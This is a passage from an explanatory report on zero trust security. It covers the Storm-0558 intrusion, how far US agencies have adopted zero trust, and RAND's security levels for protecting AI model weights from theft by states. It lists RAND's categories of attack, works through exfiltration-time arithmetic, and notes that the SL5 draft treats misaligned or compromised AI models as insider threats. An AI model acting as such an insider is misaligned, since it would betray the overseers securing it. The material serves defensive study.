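Google had adopted the first of these as far as it could after Operation Aurora, a 2009 intrusion that investigators also link to Storm-0558. BeyondCorp was only part of its response, because Google rebuilt its identity system as well as its network.

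The forged tokens passed every access check, but CISA recreated most of the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have read mail without leaving entries in the mailbox log. The State Department caught the group because it had prepared for an intruder who was already inside.

### What Microsoft changed

Between June 24 and July 3, 2023, Microsoft revoked the key, corrected the software that had accepted it for business mail, and replaced its other signing keys. Storm-0558 switched to phishing almost immediately, which suggests that its access had ended.

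In November 2023 Microsoft announced a wider program, the Secure Future Initiative, and later tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. By September 2024 it had reported that it stored the signing keys for consumer and business accounts in special hardware modules and changed the keys automatically. These steps match the Board's advice, but the evidence for them comes mainly from Microsoft.

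Microsoft also stopped reserving important logs for customers who paid extra. According to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), Microsoft tested free advanced logging with a few agencies in 2024 and then extended it to all of them. This may be the most important change for other potential victims, though the Board heard that few organizations analyzed the mailbox log in detail even when they had it.

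### How far agencies have got

Federal agencies had not completed the move to zero trust when M-22-09's deadline passed in September 2024. In its *FY26 Cybersecurity Priorities Memo* (2024), issued a few weeks earlier, the White House had asked them for new plans giving the current maturity of each agency's most important systems and a target for the end of fiscal 2026.

The latest official account is *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance*, published on November 18, 2026, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO reviewed 22 civilian agencies and found that, as of August, only five had fully addressed the guidance it selected: the Departments of Veterans Affairs, Labor and Transportation, the General Services Administration, and the Social Security Administration.

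Bracken (2026), in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, reports that 13 of the 22 agencies had documented the maturity of all their key systems, six had done so in part, and three not at all. The headline goes too far because GAO judged plans and documents, which may not reflect how strong an agency's controls are.

The gaps are still worrying. GAO told several departments, including Agriculture, Education and Energy, to finish identifying the "actors" in their systems, which in NIST's guidance include programs as well as people. An agency can't apply least privilege to an account it doesn't know about. Homeland Security, which contains CISA, had not fully documented how its own systems compare with CISA's model.

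The Defense Department has a separate deadline in 2027. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that 4 of the 24 business programs it examined had no zero trust plan.

Meanwhile some of the surrounding rules have changed. President Trump signed a cybersecurity order in June 2025 that, according to GovCIO's *Zero Trust Helps Federal Agencies Move Software to Production Faster*, directed agencies to prioritize zero trust. None of the OMB memoranda that the White House lists from January 2025 to early July 2026 has a title suggesting that it replaces M-22-09. But the administration has withdrawn or ended several measures that grew out of SolarWinds:

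- In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who were then investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone companies.
- In January 2026 OMB dropped the requirement that software suppliers attest to secure development practices. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes its complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Agencies may now set their own requirements.
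- In May 2026 OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) rescinded the 2021 logging rules, on which M-22-09 had relied.

The case for changing the logging rules was reasonable. GAO had found that 20 of 23 agencies missed the August 2023 deadline for advanced logging, and OMB argued that most agencies could not afford to store vast amounts of data with no clear use. Agencies must now keep searchable logs for at least six months and set priorities by risk, Federal News Network reports. But six months may be too short for a patient intruder. Almost nine months passed between the first malicious SolarWinds update and its discovery, so an agency that kept only the minimum would have lost the record of how the intruders got in.

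### Criticisms of hype, cost and measurement

Some critics complain that vendors use the term "zero trust" so loosely that it means little. Kindervag used it for a way of designing a whole network, but companies now apply it to single products. Even specialist journalists can misstate the idea. Bracken writes that following the guidance can give organizations confidence that "their security perimeters can be trusted", which is nearly the opposite of zero trust. A late 2023 survey of 303 security leaders by the research firm Gartner found that 56 percent of organizations pursued zero trust mainly because others called it best practice.

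Zero trust is defined well enough that an auditor can check, for example, whether an agency still accepts text-message codes or sends unencrypted traffic. NIST's practical guide, Special Publication 1800-35 (2025), also casts doubt on the idea that a single product can provide zero trust. Over about four years, NIST and 24 companies produced 19 example builds that combine commercial products in different ways. Criticism of the term is fair when applied to much of the marketing, but it doesn't count against the design.

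Cost is a more serious objection. The 19 builds show that the products can work together, but also that integrating them takes a lot of expert work, and NIST acknowledges that every organization needs a custom design. M-22-09 told agencies to fund the first two years from existing budgets or special funds, and officials have since cited limited staff and funding among the reasons they fell short.

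Old systems make zero trust harder and more expensive to adopt. M-22-09 acknowledges that mainframes may have no compatible detection software. OMB's *Administration Cybersecurity Priorities for the FY 2025 Budget* (2023) told agencies to prioritize modernizing important systems that could not meet zero trust requirements. Replacing a payments system that has run for decades can cost far more than the security controls around it.

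Defenders of zero trust can answer that an organization may adopt it in stages, putting a gate in front of an old system until that system can be replaced. In Gartner's survey, 78 percent of the organizations with a zero trust strategy were spending less than a quarter of their security budget on it. But partial adoption is affordable partly because it leaves the hardest systems for later. The strategies in the survey typically covered half or less of an organization's systems and, by respondents' own estimates, reduced its overall risk by a quarter or less.

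The third criticism is that maturity scores measure the controls installed rather than the harm avoided. An agency can earn credit for buying the right logs even if nobody reads them. A few analysts protected the State Department by writing a good rule and taking an ambiguous alert seriously, which a score can easily leave out.

GAO replies that leaders who don't know the state of their systems can't direct money and staff to the weakest ones. That is a good reason to keep scores as a planning tool, but it doesn't make them a measure of safety. Counting breaches isn't enough either, since an agency with poor monitoring may miss breaches and so report few. The time an agency takes to detect and remove a red team is a better measure, if the exercise is unannounced.

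### The evidence on breaches

No public study shows convincingly how much zero trust as a whole reduces the number of breaches. IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* reports come closest, though IBM sells zero trust products. In the 2021 edition, a breach cost organizations with mature zero trust programs an average of $3.28 million, compared with $5.04 million for those without one. But every organization in the sample had suffered a breach, so the figures can't show whether zero trust prevents them. Organizations with mature programs probably also have better staff and backups, which would lower their costs anyway.

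The evidence for individual controls is stronger. Meyer and colleagues (2023), researchers at Microsoft, compared accounts on the company's cloud login service with and without a second factor. They estimated that a second factor cut the risk of compromise by more than 99 percent, and by 98.56 percent where the password had already leaked. People who turn on a second factor may be more careful in other ways, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. However, the study measured account takeovers, and the SolarWinds intruders and Storm-0558 could forge an account's tokens without taking it over.

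A better test of the whole design would be to have the same red team attack many organizations before and after they adopt it, and to compare the results with those from organizations that have not yet started. This would be possible because some agencies are further along than others. CISA's paired exercises of August 2026 are a small step in this direction, but covered only two organizations.

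## Protecting AI model weights from theft by states

Microsoft could end the Storm-0558 intrusion by revoking the stolen key, but an AI company cannot revoke stolen model weights, the numbers that training adjusts until a model performs well. Anyone with the weight files and enough suitable hardware can run the model without contacting its owner, so a thief's copy stays useful after the company has found the intruder and closed every gap.

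*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research institute RAND, argues that weights need special protection because nearly everything expensive about a model goes into them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than a cent per thousand words, and a thief can do it without the owner's monitoring or restrictions. RAND knows of one or two leading models that have already leaked irretrievably, and cites reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

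Even if the weights are secure, attackers can copy a model's abilities through ordinary queries, a method called distillation. Engineers can also pass on from memory the algorithmic insights behind the model, which are the subject of a separate RAND report in 2026.

### Attackers and their methods

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors (ways to get closer to the weights) in nine categories. Any company's security team would recognize four of the categories: running unauthorized code, abusing existing credentials, undermining the access control system (as Storm-0558 did by forging tokens), and bypassing that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights.

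The other five are:

- attacks specific to AI, such as flaws in machine learning software;
- unusual access to data or networks, such as reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions;
- physical intrusion, up to armed break-ins;
- attacks through suppliers;
- human intelligence, including bribery, extortion and placing a spy among job applicants.

Zero trust mostly addresses the four familiar categories of attack. RAND warns that strength against one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a bribed technician can still steal the weights from a company with excellent access checks.

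The study also sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and experts scored how likely each class was to succeed with each method. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for everyone below OC4, where state operations begin. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but agreed much less about attacks through spies, suppliers or physical access. RAND suspects that its scores for states are too low, because national security officials said the vast majority of the top-level attacks they knew of had never become public.

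### The five security levels

Each security level is meant to stop the attackers in the matching class, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds | Stage of CISA's zero trust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, access logs, a second login factor | Traditional |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside testing | Initial |
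| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Central storage, narrow software interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security | Advanced |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, encryption in use, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers | Optimal |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers | None beyond SL4's |

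As the last column shows, RAND explicitly includes zero trust in its security levels. It also lists zero trust among the fundamentals that several experts considered critical at any level. At SL2, however, staff may work with the weights only from the internal network or through a VPN, which is the kind of rule Google abandoned with BeyondCorp. This rule is compatible with zero trust as long as being on the network is never enough by itself to grant access.

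RAND states the assumption of compromise most clearly at SL3, where defenders "must assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities". The attacker may be an employee, may know of a flaw that nobody else has found, or may have studied the system for longer than its developers did. At SL4, RAND stops trusting software at critical points and wants hardware to enforce the rules. The reasoning is similar to zero trust, though RAND doesn't present it that way.

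In 2024 RAND judged that SL5, the highest of its five security levels, was not yet possible. Experts disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

### What still protects the weights after a break-in

Several of RAND's measures are meant to work even if an intruder has taken over an AI researcher's laptop and holds a valid token.

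The first defense is to keep fewer copies of the weights. At SL2, researchers may copy weights to other servers, provided the company tracks the copies or searches for them. SL3 requires centralized storage, so there are fewer places where an intruder could find the weights and that defenders must monitor.

When few people have access to a model's weights, most stolen accounts can't be used to reach them. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to something like the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. Narrow interfaces make access easier to cut, because most researchers need to run a model or experiment on it but don't need to read its files. An interface that returns only results lets them do their work and gives an intruder with their account much less to steal.

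With two-person approval, one compromised account cannot authorize a sensitive operation, and a single dishonest employee can do less harm. But the second person adds little protection if they approve every request without reading it.

A company can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them, and an intruder who controls the server might read them then. Confidential computing protects them during use by confining the decrypted weights to an area of the hardware that even the server's administrator can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as the next strategic step, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

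At SL4, RAND also wants companies to have staff regularly try to steal the weights, both by hand and with automated tools. This applies Microsoft's red team exercise to a single target, the weights.

### How limits on outgoing data slow a theft

Weights have one property that helps defenders, which is that the files are enormous. A company can therefore cap the rate at which data leave the machines that hold them. The time a theft takes is

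time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ outgoing bits per second

This example uses a model with a trillion weights of two bytes (16 bits) each, or 2 terabytes in all. The last column assumes that the thief first shrinks the weights to half a byte each, a common technique that somewhat reduces the model's quality.

| Outgoing rate | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Compressed copy (0.5 terabytes) |
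|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 5.1 years | 15 months |

At 10 gigabits a second, the theft could be over before an analyst responds to the first alert. At 1 megabit a second, defenders have half a year to notice it, or about six weeks if the thief compresses the weights first. Compression requires computing power near the weights, so restricting what software can run there reinforces the data limit.

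A patient thief is harder to deal with. An intruder who uses the whole megabit crowds out legitimate traffic and will probably attract attention, but the traffic of one who uses a tenth of it may look normal. At that rate the theft takes fifteen months, as the last row shows, but RAND notes that most advanced intruders persist for years before anyone discovers them. The cap doesn't separate theft from legitimate use, so defenders have to use the time it gives them to look for the intruder. The delay also gives the model time to become outdated, so even a successful slow theft may yield less.

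RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these bandwidth caps. Some called them incredibly useful and said they would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and would greatly harm legitimate use. The effect on legitimate use depends partly on what the model is for. A cap of one megabit per second allows roughly 20,000 words of plain text per second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a public chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

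### The SL5 draft standard

RAND's benchmark for SL5 lists measures, most of which still needed development. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, is trying to turn them into something companies can build. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers the parts that take longest, such as buildings and chips. The goal is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft describes the adversary as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

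The design has two nested zones. The outer one, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. It contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected models and the machines that need direct access to their weights. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may program there interactively. Researchers, and AI models doing research, run less thoroughly checked experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves.

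In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, hardware limits the rate at which data can leave each enclave. They intend this limit to prevent theft "even if other security measures fail". That phrase makes it safe to infer that this is an assume-breach design, although the draft uses neither "assume breach" nor "zero trust". They don't specify the rate, but they suggest ways to make a lower limit workable, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. They also acknowledge that the method only works if a model is much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave.

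Other parts of the draft seem to return to perimeter defense. It calls for windowless rooms that block radio signals, double-doored entrances that admit one person at a time, and at least two authorized people present whenever anyone is inside. It also bars the SL5 Network from connecting to the public internet, where BeyondCorp put Google's applications.

This is less of a reversal than it seems. The Jericho Forum complained that businesses had to keep making holes in their perimeters. The draft's main use case is a company whose AI systems do research internally, and such a company has far less need for holes. The draft also combines its strong perimeter with checks that assume the perimeter has failed. Machines get very little trust for being inside it. AI chips must prove their identity to one another before exchanging data, and must keep their contents secret from the servers they are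 installed in.

Air gaps sometimes fail. RAND includes ways across them among its 38 attack vectors and lists Iran's nuclear program among the well-defended victims of past breaches. An isolated system also still needs software updates and training data from outside, and in the SolarWinds attack a trusted update carried malware. The draft requires companies to isolate and screen outside data before letting it in, but Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not enough against sophisticated attackers.

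Today's chips are another weak point. Memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on the server's main processor, and commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so the draft urges AI companies to tell chipmakers what they require while the next generation is still being designed.

The draft also treats misaligned or compromised AI models as a form of insider threat, and for now relies on its existing defenses against states to address them.

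### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta) puts both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". By any of these accounts, neither company is equipped to stop a determined state.

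Anthropic disputed how the report described the assessments, and said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters, which could not verify the report. Anthropic's objection casts some doubt on the exact rating, since an outsider may miss controls that a company does not disclose, but less on the main finding, which Anthropic had itself conceded. Faisal writes that, in an August risk report, the company described sophisticated insiders and states using chains of unknown flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could stop them.

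The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* also placed the leading companies at roughly SL3, and reviewed what they have published about their plans:

- Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes two steps toward SL4. The company allows only approved programs to run, and it limits outgoing data, though through its network equipment rather than the dedicated hardware that SL4 requires. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets security goals for about the next year.
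- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises extra security during development for any model that reaches, or is forecast to reach, its "Critical" level of capability, even if the company never releases it.

The essay criticizes OpenAI's promise for leaving the measures and the timetable vague or unstated. A dangerous internal model might also never be tested, and so never trigger the extra protection.

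Recent incidents make the low ratings easier to believe. In April 2026, unauthorized users reportedly reached Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. They could use the model, which is different from copying its weights. In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that the effort was part of a program for finding bugs. The break-in shows that a small team with an AI model could get inside a leading AI company, but it doesn't establish that the team could have reached the weights.

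Both companies are trying to catch up. One approach is to hire from US intelligence to counter state espionage (Constantin, 2026), and OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA.

### Is SL5 worth attempting?

Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, has argued for a national sprint to SL5. The case for starting now is largely that some SL5 measures may take years to put in place. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that on the current path AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, the first year of the draft standard's target. A model that can do such research is what a rival state would most want to steal.

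A forum commenter, jbash, argued that fully state-proof security does not exist. The reply was that an 80 to 90 percent chance of resisting for two years would be enough. RAND also sets a modest standard for SL5, defining it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

The reply is right that security is a matter of odds and time, but the odds are worse when several companies have comparable models. If five companies each have a 90 percent chance of preventing theft, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five prevent it is only 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it falls to 33 percent. A state needs to succeed only once, so a rapid security effort by one company would achieve much less than a standard that all of them meet. There is also no known way to measure whether a system has an 80 percent chance of preventing theft or a 30 percent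 chance.

The strongest practical objection is that these measures would hinder research. Among the measures for SL4 and SL5, RAND's experts disagreed most about those that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Under the draft standard, an engineer can't fix a problem inside an enclave by trying things out on the spot. Companies that train one model across several sites might have to carry encrypted disks from site to site, perhaps once a day, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may prove infeasible. A company that adopts these measures alone risks falling behind its competitors.

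The Task Force proposes preparing now and accepting the slowdown only when it becomes necessary. This is a sensible compromise, but a company could realize only afterwards that it had waited too long, and switching on SL5 would not protect weights that a state had already copied.

Some of the work is probably beyond private companies. RAND expects SL5 to require help from the national security community. An employer can check references and ask for disclosures, but it can't vet staff as thoroughly as a government granting security clearances, and the NSA's strongest network encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors. But Anne Neuberger, the former White House official who had counted the victims of SolarWinds, told the Financial Times that companies could do much more with their own resources, and that the government should require them to.
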